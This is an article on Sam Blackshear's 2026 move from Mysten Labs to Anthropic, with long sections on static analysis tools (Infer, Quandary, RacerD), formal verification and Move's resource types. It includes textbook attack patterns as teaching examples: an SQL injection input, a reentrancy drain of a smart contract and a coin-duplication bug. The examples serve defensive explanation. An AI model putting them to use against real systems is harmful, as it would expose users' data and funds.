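# Sam Blackshear's move from Mysten Labs to Anthropic for defensive security research

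## The announcement and what followed at Mysten Labs

Sam Blackshear is a computer scientist who created the programming language Move and co-founded Mysten Labs, the company that first developed the Sui blockchain. In August 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving his job as Mysten's chief technology officer to work on defensive security research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. Defensive security research is a broad term that covers finding faults in software before attackers do, repairing them, and building programs so that whole kinds of fault cannot occur.

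News reports of the move draw on Blackshear's post. *Fuite des cerveaux crypto vers l'IA ?*, an article on the French cryptocurrency site Cryptoast, translates much of it, including his reasons. He wrote that he had always been happiest when working directly on technical problems while exploring new areas of research, and that the new job offered both. He also wrote that he was especially keen to work on cybersecurity while the balance of power between attackers and defenders is shifting.

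The remark about timing is testable, but it doesn't specify which side is gaining. In Cryptoast's French, the balance between attackers and defenders is only "en train d'évoluer" (changing). Both sides can use a language model that finds faults easily. An attacker needs only one fault that works, while a defender has to find and repair all those that matter and then get the repairs onto other people's machines. But the defender has the source code and can search it before the program is released. Either side might be gaining, or attackers might gain for a few years until the old faults run out.

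### From program analysis to blockchains

Blackshear studied computer science and philosophy at Williams College and earned a doctorate in programming languages at the University of Colorado Boulder, according to *Sam Blackshear*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff. Sui's official biography, also titled *Sam Blackshear*, adds that he spent five years in academic research there, working on static analysis for security and performance. Before joining Facebook, now Meta, in October 2015, he had held research positions there and at Microsoft. He stayed at Facebook for six years, worked on tools that check the company's code for faults, and rose to principal engineer.

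At Facebook he also created Move, the language for a digital currency that the company first called Libra and later Diem. Diem was to be a stablecoin, a token whose issuer ties its price to ordinary money. Meta abandoned the plan in 2022 under heavy pressure from regulators, according to Fortune's short company profile *Sui*. Blackshear had already left and, in 2021, founded Mysten Labs with four colleagues from Meta (Evan Cheng, Adeniyi Abiodun, George Danezis and Kostas Chalkias). They continued developing the technology they had been building and launched Sui in 2023. Cheng became chief executive. He had spent 16 years at technology companies including Apple and Facebook, according to Blockworks' *Mysten Labs Launches Blockchain Platform Sui*, and had worked with Blackshear on Diem and Move. Mysten Labs has its headquarters in Palo Alto and more than 150 employees, according to its *News*.

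Blackshear came to blockchains from program analysis, and he has worked on checking programs throughout his career. Most coverage of his departure described him as a cryptocurrency founder, which he was for nearly five years.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and two ways of checking code

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in identical copies. Users send transactions signed with a secret key. The computers check them, vote on which to accept and in what order, and then update their copies. No single operator can alter the record, so none can cancel a payment that went wrong.

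A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves digital assets according to its own rules. It might run an auction or lend out money that users have deposited. Anyone can call it, including attackers, and the network runs the code exactly as written. A fault can do more harm than one in an ordinary business program because it can let a stranger steal the deposits in a single transaction, and there is no bank to help recover them.

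A toy example shows what such a fault looks like. Suppose a contract keeps a table of balances and offers one operation, the transfer of *n* coins from one account to another. The program works in four steps:

1. It reads the sender's balance.
2. It reads the receiver's balance.
3. It writes back the sender's balance less *n*.
4. It writes back the receiver's balance plus *n*.

This is correct for any two different people. But if Alice has 100 coins and sends 30 to herself, the program reads her balance as 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites the 70 with 130. This creates 30 new coins, and Alice can do it again.

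Nothing crashed here, and a programmer who tests the contract with transfers between Alice and Bob will never see the problem. Fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, might well try a transfer from an account to itself. But the fuzzer also needs a check that detects the wrong result, because a balance of 130 doesn't look wrong on its own.

Static analysis means checking a program for faults by examining its code without running it. The analyser follows the paths that execution could take and keeps a simplified record of what each variable might hold, such as "zero", "not zero" or "could be anything". Simplification is unavoidable because a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s implies that no tool can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behaviour. The designer therefore has to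 accept some errors but can choose which kind. A cautious tool reports everything that might be a fault and overwhelms its users with false positives, which are reports of faults that don't exist. A laxer tool reports less and misses some real faults.

Static analysis works best on faults that look alike in any program, such as the use of a reference that points to nothing. One branch of it, taint analysis, follows untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, such as from a web form to a database command. A general-purpose analyser of either sort would miss the fault in Alice's transfer, because reading two numbers and writing two numbers is normal in a program and is a fault only given the contract's purpose.

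Formal verification brings that purpose in. It means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property, and the precise statement of what the program must do is its specification. For the toy contract, one sensible property is that a transfer leaves the total number of coins unchanged. If *b(i)* is the balance of account *i* before the transfer and *b′(i)* the balance after it, the specification requires

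Σ *b′(i)* = Σ *b(i)*

for every choice of sender, receiver, starting balances and *n*. When sender and receiver differ, one balance falls by *n* and another rises by *n*, the two changes cancel, and the proof goes through. When they are the same account, the total rises by *n*. The proof fails at exactly that case, and a good tool will hand the case to the programmer.

The result depends on which property somebody chose to specify. If the specification had required only that the receiver's balance rise by *n*, the faulty contract would have passed, since 130 is 100 plus 30. In *Cyber Defence*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz makes the same point about current efforts to verify ordinary software with AI: somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once real people use it.

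The other obstacle has been cost, because experts can spend years verifying one program by hand. Language models may change this. Proofs are hard to find, but a small program called a proof checker can go through a finished proof and accept it only if every step is valid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents an invalid proof, it does no damage, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. However, the checker checks only the proof, so if a model also writes the specification, someone still has to decide whether the specification is the right one.

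### What is known of the work at Anthropic

Blackshear's post gives his field as defensive security research, but his title, team, start date and projects are not public. Anthropic's *Security*, a list of the company's security announcements, has four entries between 30 July and 2 December 2026: an account of three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, a report on misuse of its models, the launch of a long-term programme called the Anthropic Cyber Mission, and a joint statement on cryptography. None is a notice of his hiring, but that means little because companies seldom announce each researcher they hire.

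Blackshear's training would suit Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do in areas such as hacking. *Frontier Red Team*, the group's own page, describes a mission of producing evidence of emerging risks and building prototype defences against them. Its recent projects include a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities at the maintainers' request, and a study of how advanced hacking ability is spreading to other developers' models. That Blackshear works there is a guess, since security research at a company of this kind could also be done by the people who protect its own systems or by those who build security products.

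Two of the group's papers from the autumn are close to the work Blackshear has done throughout his career, though he is not an author of either. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October with fifteen authors, describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which has four authors, followed on 2 December. A logic bug is a fault, like the one in Alice's transfer, in which a program breaks a rule it should obey without visibly failing.

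Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives an example of defensive work from the December paper. Claude read source code and found a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks all other software before it runs. The flaw could have let that part run unverified firmware, but it had a patch by the time Anthropic published.

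The two bylines are weak evidence of what Blackshear is doing. Someone who started on the day of an August announcement would have had at most twelve weeks before the October paper appeared and four months before the December one, and research projects often take longer than that. Some defensive work also stays private for months because researchers who find a fault tell the maintainers first and publish once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Blackshear's past work shows what he is able to do for Anthropic, but it does not establish what Anthropic has asked him to do.

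### The succession at Mysten Labs

In the same post, Blackshear handed responsibility for the company's technical vision to Cheng. He praised Cheng, in Cryptoast's translation, as someone who had personally recruited many of Mysten Labs' best technical people and had led engineering teams at Apple and Meta. A notice from the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank, *プログラミング言語「Move」の開発者、Anthropicへ移籍*, names the successor as "Evan Web3", apparently Cheng's handle on X. Its use of the handle shows how closely the reports followed the post.

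According to bitbank, Blackshear remains an adviser to Mysten Labs and the wider Sui ecosystem, and will stay involved in a Move Foundation. The foundation was still only a plan in August. Other programming languages have similar foundations, such as the Rust Foundation, which pay for maintenance and hold trademarks so that no single company controls a language many depend on. Move is a natural candidate for one because blockchains other than Sui also use it. The notice does not include how much time Blackshear will spend advising, which varies widely among advisers.

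Cheng was both chief executive and chief technology officer for about two months, until he gave up the chief executive role in a letter of 16 October 2026. Kevin Boon, the company's president, agreed to become chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *Mysten President Kevin Boon to Lead*. Cheng remained chief technology officer and took charge of a new AI unit. He said the change would give him more room for technical choices and engineering. On 5 December, Blackshear's biography on Sui's website still described him as chief technology officer.

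Boon is a lawyer who began as an associate at Shearman & Sterling. He was later lead counsel for Amazon's retail teams, handled legal matters at the payments company Block, and was general counsel of the photo-editing company Picsart. He was chief legal officer at Mysten Labs until he became president, which the company's blog announced on 9 January 2025. Blackshear left the technical post in August, and by late October the founder who replaced him had handed general management to Boon, who already helped run the company.

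Cheng explained the October change in terms of the new business, and a company that wanted an AI unit might have reshuffled its management even without the August change. The August change may still have contributed, since a chief executive who suddenly has to run technology as well may decide after two months that one person cannot do both.

Cheng wants the unit to let people delegate tasks to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf over many steps, while limiting what the agents may do. EconoTimes reports that it will have its own engineering and product teams, like a finance unit that Mysten Labs set up earlier in the summer. The Verifiable Agent Arbiter, a project announced with Google Cloud on 6 October, gives an idea of the unit's direction. It is meant to help a business check whether an agent stayed within the authority it was given. In the proposed design, customers keep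 the detailed log of the agent's actions in Google's storage. Walrus, a data-storage network also developed by Mysten Labs, holds cryptographic proofs, and Sui coordinates the process.

The system is split this way because the two sides of a dispute may not trust each other's records. If an agent has bought something its owner says it had no right to buy, a log that only the owner controls will not convince the seller. A proof stored where neither side can change it might convince the seller that nobody has doctored the log, but it cannot establish that the log was complete or truthful when first written. Mysten Labs plans to deploy first with enterprises and release more widely later, but has given no dates.

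### Crypto's loss, AI's gain?

Cryptoast interpreted the departure as part of a brain drain. According to the article, AI is drawing attention, money and people away from cryptocurrency, and will continue to do so for as long as crypto markets disappoint. Its other evidence is that Bitcoin miners, who own large sites with cheap power, are converting them to AI computing because the income is better and steadier. This is a real parallel for capital, but it concerns buildings and electricity rather than people, and Blackshear is the only person the article names who has moved from crypto to AI.

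In his farewell post, Blackshear cited hands-on work and a new field, reasons that a chief technology officer in any industry might have after five years. Neither reason concerns the state of the crypto market. People do not always give all their reasons in a farewell post, and money or the prospects of the Sui token may have played a part, but the post is not evidence that they did.

AI companies are attracting people from far beyond crypto. In June 2026, Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* on a run of hires from universities and public policy. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Two philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had gone to OpenAI. Pay partly explains these moves. The median salary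 of American professors in philosophy, political science and economics lies between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Access may matter more, since outsiders cannot see the most advanced systems or the decisions about them.

Security specialists are also in demand. In the same month, Meta hired several leaders and other employees of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for businesses that use AI, including tools that automatically attack a customer's own systems to find weak points. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described the hires as coming while AI labs were putting more effort into agent security and the White House was weighing which models to hold back. Blackshear fits this pattern at least as well as the crypto one, because he has a doctorate in program analysis and AI companies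 were looking for people who know how to find and prevent faults in code.

Showing a drain from crypto to AI would require knowing how many developers leave crypto companies in a year, how many of those go to AI, how many newcomers replace them, and how these figures compare with earlier years. If a company of 150 people loses a tenth of its staff in an ordinary year, that is fifteen departures, and one more, however prominent, does not reveal a trend. A founder's exit can matter a great deal to his own company without being typical. Skills can also move from crypto to AI without anyone changing employer. Two months later, Mysten Labs was building an AI business of its own, with a founder in charge.

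The price of the SUI token is no better as a guide. It slipped slightly on the news, according to the headline of МирТесен's *Сооснователь Mysten Labs Сэм Блэкшир покинул компанию ради Anthropic*, a repost on a Russian media platform. Crypto tokens tend to rise and fall together, so a first step would be to take out the movement of the market. Economists do this with an event study, which computes an abnormal return

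*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* *R*ₘ)

where *R* is the token's return on the day, *R*ₘ is the return of the market as a whole, and *α* and *β* come from fitting the token's earlier returns to the market's. The abnormal return then has to stand out from the token's usual daily noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 4 per cent, to take a round number, a fall of less than about 8 per cent beyond the market's own would pass for an ordinary day. A slight dip is nowhere near that. And had SUI dropped by a fifth, it would have told us what traders thought of Mysten Labs without Blackshear, which has no bearing on whether he is right about attackers and defenders.

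## Static analysis in use at Facebook

Blackshear's doctoral research was about false alarms. *Thresher* (Blackshear, Chang and Sridharan, 2013) looks for a common memory leak in Android apps, in which part of an app still points to a closed screen, so the phone cannot reclaim the memory. A standard analysis, which works out what might point to what but ignores the order in which statements run, raised 572 alarms on seven apps. Thresher tries to disprove each alarm by working backwards from the statements that could create the suspicious link, collecting the conditions that must have held along each path. If every path ends in a contradiction, such as a variable that would need two different values at once, no run of the program can create the link. Thresher disproved 28 per cent of the false alarms without annotations. A single annotation, about a table that Android's empty hash maps share,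 cut the alarms to 311, and Thresher then disproved 87 per cent of the false ones. The researchers found real leaks in five of the apps.

### One summary per procedure

Without the annotation, Thresher took more than an hour to analyse one of those apps. That is too long for a programmer waiting to submit a change, and Facebook's codebases received thousands of changes a day. Infer, the company's analyser for Java, C++ and Objective-C, had to be much faster. It came out of academic research and Monoidics, a start-up that Facebook bought in 2013. Blackshear helped add new kinds of checks to it.

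*Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI* (Blackshear, Distefano and Villard, 2017) explains how Infer analyses a program. A program consists of procedures, named blocks of code that can call one another. Infer works out which procedures call which and starts with those that call no others. It analyses each procedure once and stores a summary, a short record of the effects that matter for the fault in question. When it reaches a procedure that calls an earlier one, it uses the earlier procedure's summary instead of reading its code again. If procedures call each other in a circle, Infer repeats the analysis until their summaries stop changing.

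Because Infer works from the bottom up, it analyses a procedure before it has any information about the callers. It uses a placeholder for every value that will come from outside the procedure. The procedure's summary might record, for example, that it writes to field *f* of whatever object the caller passes in. When Infer later analyses a caller, it replaces the placeholder with that caller's object.

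Summaries also have to stay small. An early design for the race detector described below stored the full chain of calls behind every entry. In a toy program of seven procedures, the top summary grew to 55 units. The team switched to storing only the latest call and rebuilding the chain when there was something to report.

When a programmer changes two procedures, the summaries of all the other procedures are still in the database. Infer can re-analyse just those two to find faults in the changed code, but a complete update also has to cover their direct and indirect callers. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), an article by the company's own specialists, Infer processed a change within 15 minutes on average, but could take more than an hour on a whole app. Meta runs Infer on every code change for its main apps. *Compositional taint analysis for enforcing security policies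 at scale* describes an Amazon taint analyser that reuses summaries in the same way to give quick results at code review.

Simpler tools are fast because they look at one procedure at a time, but they miss many faults. Infer found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used a date without checking that it had received one. The missing value came from several calls further down, and Infer's explanation of the fault ran to 61 steps. The team reported 15 faults to OpenSSL, whose maintainers fixed them all. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) reports that, for several types of fault, most of those Infer found spanned more than one procedure.

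### Quandary: following untrusted data

Quandary applied the same method to taint analysis, which looks for paths that untrusted data could take from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, such as a database command. The short program below looks up a user by the name a visitor typed into a web form. It follows the pattern of an example in *Do You Speak My Language*, slides from the Black Hat security conference.

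```
showPage():
    name = readForm("name")        # source
    findUser(name)

findUser(n):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + n + "'"
    runQuery(query)

runQuery(q):
    database.execute(q)            # sink
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into one that is true for every user, and the database returns the whole table. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language of the query. No single procedure here looks wrong. `runQuery` does what its name suggests, and `showPage` never touches the database. A taint analyser finds the fault by working upwards from the bottom:

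| Procedure | Summary |
|---|---|
| `runQuery(q)` | The value of `q` reaches an SQL sink |
| `findUser(n)` | The value of `n` reaches an SQL sink, through `runQuery` |
| `showPage()` | Form data reaches an SQL sink, through `findUser` and `runQuery` |

The analyser can't determine what `q` will contain in `runQuery`, so the summary is conditional: there is a problem if the value is untrusted. In `findUser`, `query` contains `n`, so the analyser substitutes `query` for `q` in the stored summary and gets the same warning about `n`. In `showPage`, the value comes from a source, so the condition holds and the analyser reports the path. If another page calls `findUser` with a fixed name, the same summary applies and produces no report.

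Programs also call library code that the analyser cannot read. Infer's programmer documentation page *Module Quandary.TaintSpec* lists three ways to handle such a call: Quandary could pass the taint to the returned value, to the object whose method the program called, or to one particular argument.

A sanitizer is a function that makes untrusted data safe, for instance by neutralising the quotation marks in a name. If `findUser` passed `n` through one before building the query, its summary would contain no flow to the sink and `showPage` would get no warning. Users can add their own sources, sinks and sanitizers to the short built-in lists, according to Infer's manual page, *Quandary*. The analysis depends heavily on those lists, because Quandary reports nothing about data from an unlisted source, and a listed sanitizer ends the flow whether or not it works properly.

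Blackshear wrote much of Quandary, judging by the commit history in a copy of the source code on Educoder. Infer 0.13.0 ran it by default. Infer's developers later moved taint analysis into Pulse, a more general checker, and removed Quandary in Infer 1.3.0, released in May 2026. Claude had already ported Quandary to Move by then.

### RacerD and the true positives theorem

RacerD, another part of Infer, looks for data races. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing makes them take turns. For example, if two threads each add 1 to a counter set to 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost.

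Testing often misses such faults because they appear only when the timing is unlucky. Checking every possible timing is hopeless. Two threads of *n* instructions each can interleave in

C(2*n*, *n*) = (2*n*)! / (*n*!)²

ways. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *RacerD*, calculated that for only 40 instructions per thread, a machine checking a billion orderings a second would need more than 3.4 million years.

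RacerD ignores the orderings. For each method (a procedure in Java), it summarizes which fields the method reads or writes, whether it holds a lock (a token that only one thread can hold at a time) when it does so, and whether it runs on the app's main thread. RacerD then compares the summaries in pairs. It reports a race when two accesses touch the same field, unless both are reads, both happen under the lock, or both happen on the main thread.

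Suppose the main thread writes a counter while holding the lock and reads it without the lock, and background threads only read it, always with the lock. This is safe, and programmers do it on purpose to save time. Then somebody adds a background method that takes the lock and writes the counter. The new method looks safe, but its write can happen during the main thread's unlocked read, and RacerD reports those two accesses.

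The team originally planned to prove programs free of data races. It began this work in early 2016 and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Late that year, engineers on Facebook's Android app asked for help sooner. They were about to split News Feed layout across several threads, which meant reusing hundreds of classes written for a single thread. They wanted reports that developers would act on, delivered within 15 minutes of a code change, and they did not want to have to annotate by hand which lock protects what first.

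To avoid the false positives of a cautious analyser, the team gave up on proving code free of races and reported only likely ones. RacerD compares accesses that look the same in the code, such as two uses of `x.f`, and doesn't check whether `x` and `y` might be two names for one object, so it can miss races. According to Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Blackshear tried to address another source of missed races with an analysis of objects that escape from the method that created them, but it raised too many false positives and never went into production.

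A comparison with Chord, an older tool designed to catch every race except those involving a few language features, suggests that the loss was small. On eight open-source programs, RacerD raised less than a third as many alarms as Chord. On the largest, with about 176,000 lines, it took 21.5 seconds, while Chord took an hour and 47 minutes. Blackshear and colleagues checked the alarms for two of the programs by hand. In a small web-page downloader, 6 of Chord's 30 alarms were real. RacerD raised 9, all real, including Chord's 6. That is a good result, but two programs are a small sample, and the people judging the alarms had built RacerD.

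RacerD thus offered neither of the usual guarantees, since it could both miss races and report races that do not exist. Gorogiannis and colleagues wanted to know why it worked so well anyway, and proved a theorem about a slightly modified version, RacerDX. They assumed an idealised language in which a program may take either branch at every "if" and may leave a loop after any number of rounds, whatever the conditions in the code. They also assumed that no procedure calls itself, directly or through others.

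Let *A* be the set of races that can happen in the actual program, *I* the set that can happen in its idealised version, and *R* the set that the analyser reports. The traditional guarantee is *A* ⊆ *R*, which means that every real race gets reported, along with any number of false ones. The true positives theorem states instead that, for RacerDX,

*R* ⊆ *I*.

Every race that RacerDX reports can happen in some run of the idealised program, which ignores the actual program's conditions. Ignoring them only adds possible runs, so every race in the actual program can also happen in the idealised one. The theorem does not relate the reported races to the actual ones, so RacerDX may miss a real race or report one that the actual conditions prevent.

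A method could cause a false report of this kind if it writes to an object only after checking a flag that shows no other thread is using it. In the idealised program, the write can happen regardless of the flag. Such code was rare in Facebook's Android products, where most programmers put simple locks around large blocks, and the Android engineers had advised the team to concentrate on code that used those locks. The ban on recursive procedures is meant only to prevent false reports that are unrelated to locks or threads. If a procedure calls itself forever, the code after it never runs, so a race reported there would be false.

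The theorem helps explain RacerD's design but does not guarantee its results, because RacerD itself does not satisfy the theorem. RacerDX made 10 to 57 per cent fewer reports than RacerD on the test programs, and some of the reports it dropped may have been real races. Even so, RacerD's developers used the theorem to guide later changes, and Facebook's analysis team used it in designing new analysers. It also countered many researchers' prejudice that a tool without the traditional guarantee must be a collection of tricks.

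### Why the same reports got different responses

Facebook's first deployment of Infer failed. The tool ran nightly on the whole Android codebase, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the developers who seemed best placed to handle them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70 per cent, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*.

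The developers gave two reasons. A report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how that code works. The report may also go to someone who never wrote the code. A comment during review reaches the person who made the change while they still remember it well.

This was not a controlled experiment. The batch figure rests on a couple of dozen reports, and the two sets of faults differed. By default Infer reports only new problems at review, whereas the nightly list contained problems in code that was already running, perhaps for years without visible harm, which a developer may reasonably leave alone. But the gap between almost nothing and 70 per cent is so large that it is hard to believe timing played no part. Open-source maintainers with a backlog of AI-found faults get their reports in much the same way as those first Android developers did.

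By 2019 developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged since 2014. These covered over 30 types, from faults that cross many procedures to simple style rules, so the total does not measure how many crashes, let alone attacks, were prevented. RacerD accounted for over 2,500 of the resolved issues. According to Blackshear and colleagues, hundreds of the responses to RacerD repaired races, and hundreds more only added notes about which thread the code runs on. The News Feed conversion succeeded and made scrolling more than 5 per cent faster.

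Developers fixed about half of RacerD's reports before submitting the change. The other half were not necessarily false, since a developer may fix a race in a later change or find that its cause lies in another team's code. To estimate how many were false, the team used another Facebook check, which flags useless assignments in C++ and in theory makes no mistakes. Developers fixed only 70 per cent of its reports straight away. The team subtracted the 30 per cent they left unfixed from the 50 per cent left unfixed for RacerD, and guessed that RacerD's false positive rate was about 20 per cent.

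Subtraction is slightly generous here. If developers immediately fix 70 per cent of the true reports and none of the false ones, the false share *f* satisfies

0.7 × (1 − *f*) = 0.5,

which gives about 29 per cent. On the other hand, the team expected developers to fix fewer true races than useless assignments on the spot, and if the share were 60 per cent, *f* would be about 17 per cent. Samples of ignored reports also fitted a figure of around 20. The authors did not claim to know the rate, because programmers sometimes could not tell whether a report was true even after hours of inspection.

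### The faults that no one counted

During the News Feed conversion, only three races that RacerD had missed were known to have reached production. All three were missed because of bugs in the tool, which the team later fixed. The low number surprised RacerD's designers, who knew they could easily construct races it would miss. They warned that others might have gone unnoticed. A race may corrupt a value once in a million runs and leave nothing in the crash logs to show the cause.

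Security faults are even harder to count. The best figures come from Zoncolan, a separate taint analyser for the more than 100 million lines of code behind Facebook's website. Infer's taint analysis uses ideas from Zoncolan, but the published accounts do not credit Blackshear with Zoncolan itself. Over six months, Zoncolan detected 43.3 per cent of the severe security bugs that the company found, more than either manual reviews or the bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security faults. The company knew of about 11 that Zoncolan had missed.

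Both numbers depend on what people found by other means. If as many severe bugs had gone undiscovered as were found, Zoncolan's share of the total would have been about 22 per cent. The 11 misses include only faults of a kind that Zoncolan already had a rule for and that a reviewer, an outside researcher or an incident later revealed. A flaw that an attacker found and used quietly would appear in neither figure. The number of such flaws matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders, and *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* acknowledges that it is notoriously difficult to obtain. The figures also exclude logic bugs like the one in Alice's transfer.

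Zoncolan's designers started from a list of severe past bugs and asked how an analyser could have caught each one. Most of the bugs no longer needed an analyser, because the programming language or a secure library had since made them impossible. One such library, XHP, builds web pages so that a visitor's text cannot run as code in other people's browsers.

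## What the Move language guarantees by design and by proof

Move prevents programmers from writing certain faults in code that handles digital money, as XHP does for web pages, so nobody has to search for those faults later. Its designers were reacting to how earlier smart contract languages represent assets. In Solidity, the main language of the Ethereum blockchain, a contract that issues its own currency usually stores each customer's balance as a number in a table, like the one behind Alice's transfer. A programmer can accidentally create or destroy money, for instance by adding a deposit twice or forgetting to subtract a withdrawal, and the compiler will accept the code as ordinary arithmetic.

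Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020), in *Resources*, wrote the same small savings bank in three languages to show the difference. In simplified notation, a withdrawal from the Solidity bank works like this:

```
withdraw():
    amount = credit[caller]
    pay(caller, amount)       # also runs the caller's code
    credit[caller] = 0
```

On Ethereum, paying a contract can also run code that the contract's author wrote. Suppose an attacker has deposited 10 coins in a bank contract that holds 100. The attacker's contract calls `withdraw`, and the payment of 10 coins triggers code that calls `withdraw` again. The bank updates its table of credits only after the payment finishes, so the table still shows a credit of 10 and the bank pays another 10. After ten withdrawals the bank is empty. Programmers call this reentrancy. In 2016 it cost the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract,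 more than $60 million.

Swapping the last two lines removes the fault, but the programmer has to know to do it. Scilla, a newer language that programming researchers designed, forces every payment to the end of a procedure. But writing `emit` instead of `send` in Scilla destroys the money, and programmers have made this mistake in practice.

### Coins that a program can only move

In Move, a coin is a value with its own type, which the 2020 paper calls a resource. A program can move a resource from one place to another, but it cannot copy it or lose track of it. The bank's two procedures then mirror each other:

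```
fun deposit(coin: Coin, bank: address): Credit
fun withdraw(credit: Credit): Coin
```

A customer exchanges a coin for a credit, and later exchanges the credit for a coin. `withdraw` destroys the credit when it reads the amount, so a second withdrawal would need a second credit. The reentrancy attack also fails because every call in the version of Move these papers describe names the exact procedure it will run, so a payment cannot start a stranger's code. Alice can also give her credit to Bob, who can then withdraw the money himself. The Solidity bank would need new code to allow this.

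Move originally divided types into resources and everything else. It now has four abilities, which a programmer grants to a type one by one:

| Ability | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `copy` | Duplicating a value |
| `drop` | Discarding a value |
| `store` | Keeping a value inside other stored data |
| `key` | Keeping a value in storage in its own right |

A type can have the `copy` or `drop` ability only if all its fields have that ability, according to The Move Book, the language's online manual. Otherwise a thief could duplicate a coin by putting it inside a copyable value and copying that value. The Move Book's *Abilities* calls a value with no abilities a hot potato, because a program can only pass it on until the module that defined it takes it apart. A lender can use a hot potato to enforce a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The loan comes with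 a hot potato that only the repayment procedure can destroy, and the transaction cannot finish until it is destroyed.

On Sui, `key` marks an object, the basic unit of storage. According to The Move Book, every object has a unique 32-byte ID. The ID has neither `copy` nor `drop`, so no object can have them either. A coin on Sui is therefore a separate object with its own ID and an owner, whereas the Solidity bank has only an entry in a table. `store` also determines whether code outside the defining module can transfer an object.

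The following code defines a coin and, in another module, a procedure that pays it to Bob. It leaves out the import lines.

```
// in the coin module
public struct Coin has key, store { id: UID, value: u64 }

// in a shop's module
public fun pay(c: Coin, bob: address) {
    transfer::public_transfer(c, bob);
}
```

The shop's programmer could get `pay` wrong in several ways, and Move rejects each of these:

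| Mistake in `pay` | Why Move rejects it |
|---|---|
| Transfer `c` to Bob, then transfer `c` to Eve | The first transfer has already moved the coin |
| Copy `c` and send the copy | `Coin` lacks `copy` |
| Do nothing with `c` | `Coin` lacks `drop`, so the procedure cannot end while it still holds one |
| Create a new `Coin` with a value of a million | Only the coin module can create a `Coin` |
| Keep a reference to `c`, transfer `c`, then use the reference | The coin cannot move while a reference to it is in use |

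Inside the coin module there is less protection. To give change, the module needs a procedure that splits a coin:

```
public fun split(c: &mut Coin, n: u64, ctx: &mut TxContext): Coin {
    c.value = c.value - n;
    Coin { id: object::new(ctx), value: n }
}
```

This is correct, and if the coin is worth less than *n*, the subtraction aborts the transaction and undoes all of it. But `value` is an ordinary number, so a programmer who forgets the subtraction gets no warning, and every split would then create money. Alice's fault could also occur here if the module copied two balances into ordinary variables before writing either back. Programmers must still get the arithmetic right, but the type system confines the problem to the module that defines the coin, which is far less code to check than every program that handles one.

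### Checking the code that actually runs

A compiler turns Move source code into bytecode, a list of simpler instructions that the blockchain stores and runs. An attacker can skip the compiler and write bytecode by hand, so enforcing rules only in the compiler would not stop attacks. Move therefore has a bytecode verifier that checks every module before the network runs it.

The verifier's hardest job is checking references, which let a program read or change a value without owning it. In the last row of the table of mistakes, the reference would point to a coin that is no longer there. Reading such a reference can give unpredictable results, but a blockchain's computers must all reach the same result. Many languages avoid the problem with a garbage collector, a background process that frees memory only when nothing points to it. Its running time is hard to predict, which is a problem because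 blockchains charge for each step of a program.

*The Move Borrow Checker* (Blackshear, Nowacki and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution. The checker builds a graph as it steps through a procedure. When the program creates a reference *r* to field *f* of a value *c*, the checker adds an arrow from *c* to *r*, labelled *f*, and removes it when the program has finished with *r*. While an arrow leaves *c*, the program may not move or overwrite *c*. The paper proves that in a program that passes the check, no reference can outlive its value, and no value can change while a read-only reference to it is in use.

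The graph stays simple because Move bans references inside stored data. Every value is a tree of fields, and every reference is a path through one, such as *x/f/g*. The checker can also analyze each procedure separately, since the type signatures contain all the information it needs about the others. Infer had to compute a summary of every procedure to do this.

The checker rejects any call that passes two mutable references to the same value, so a procedure that took such references to the sender's and receiver's balances could not be given Alice's balance for both.

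The checker rejects any code it cannot prove safe. For example, if a program looks up two accounts by address, the checker treats them as the same account, so it rejects some safe code. RacerD could not be this strict with an existing app, but a new language can impose such rules before anyone writes code in it.

### The Move Prover

The Move Prover checks the arithmetic that the type system leaves alone. Blackshear was one of nine authors of the first paper on it, in 2020. Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover*, describe a later and much faster version. Their main example is a transfer between two accounts. With shorter names, its specification reads:

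```
spec transfer {
    aborts_if sender == receiver;
    aborts_if bal(sender) < n;
    aborts_if bal(receiver) + n > MAX_U64;
    ensures bal(sender) == old(bal(sender)) - n;
    ensures bal(receiver) == old(bal(receiver)) + n;
}
```

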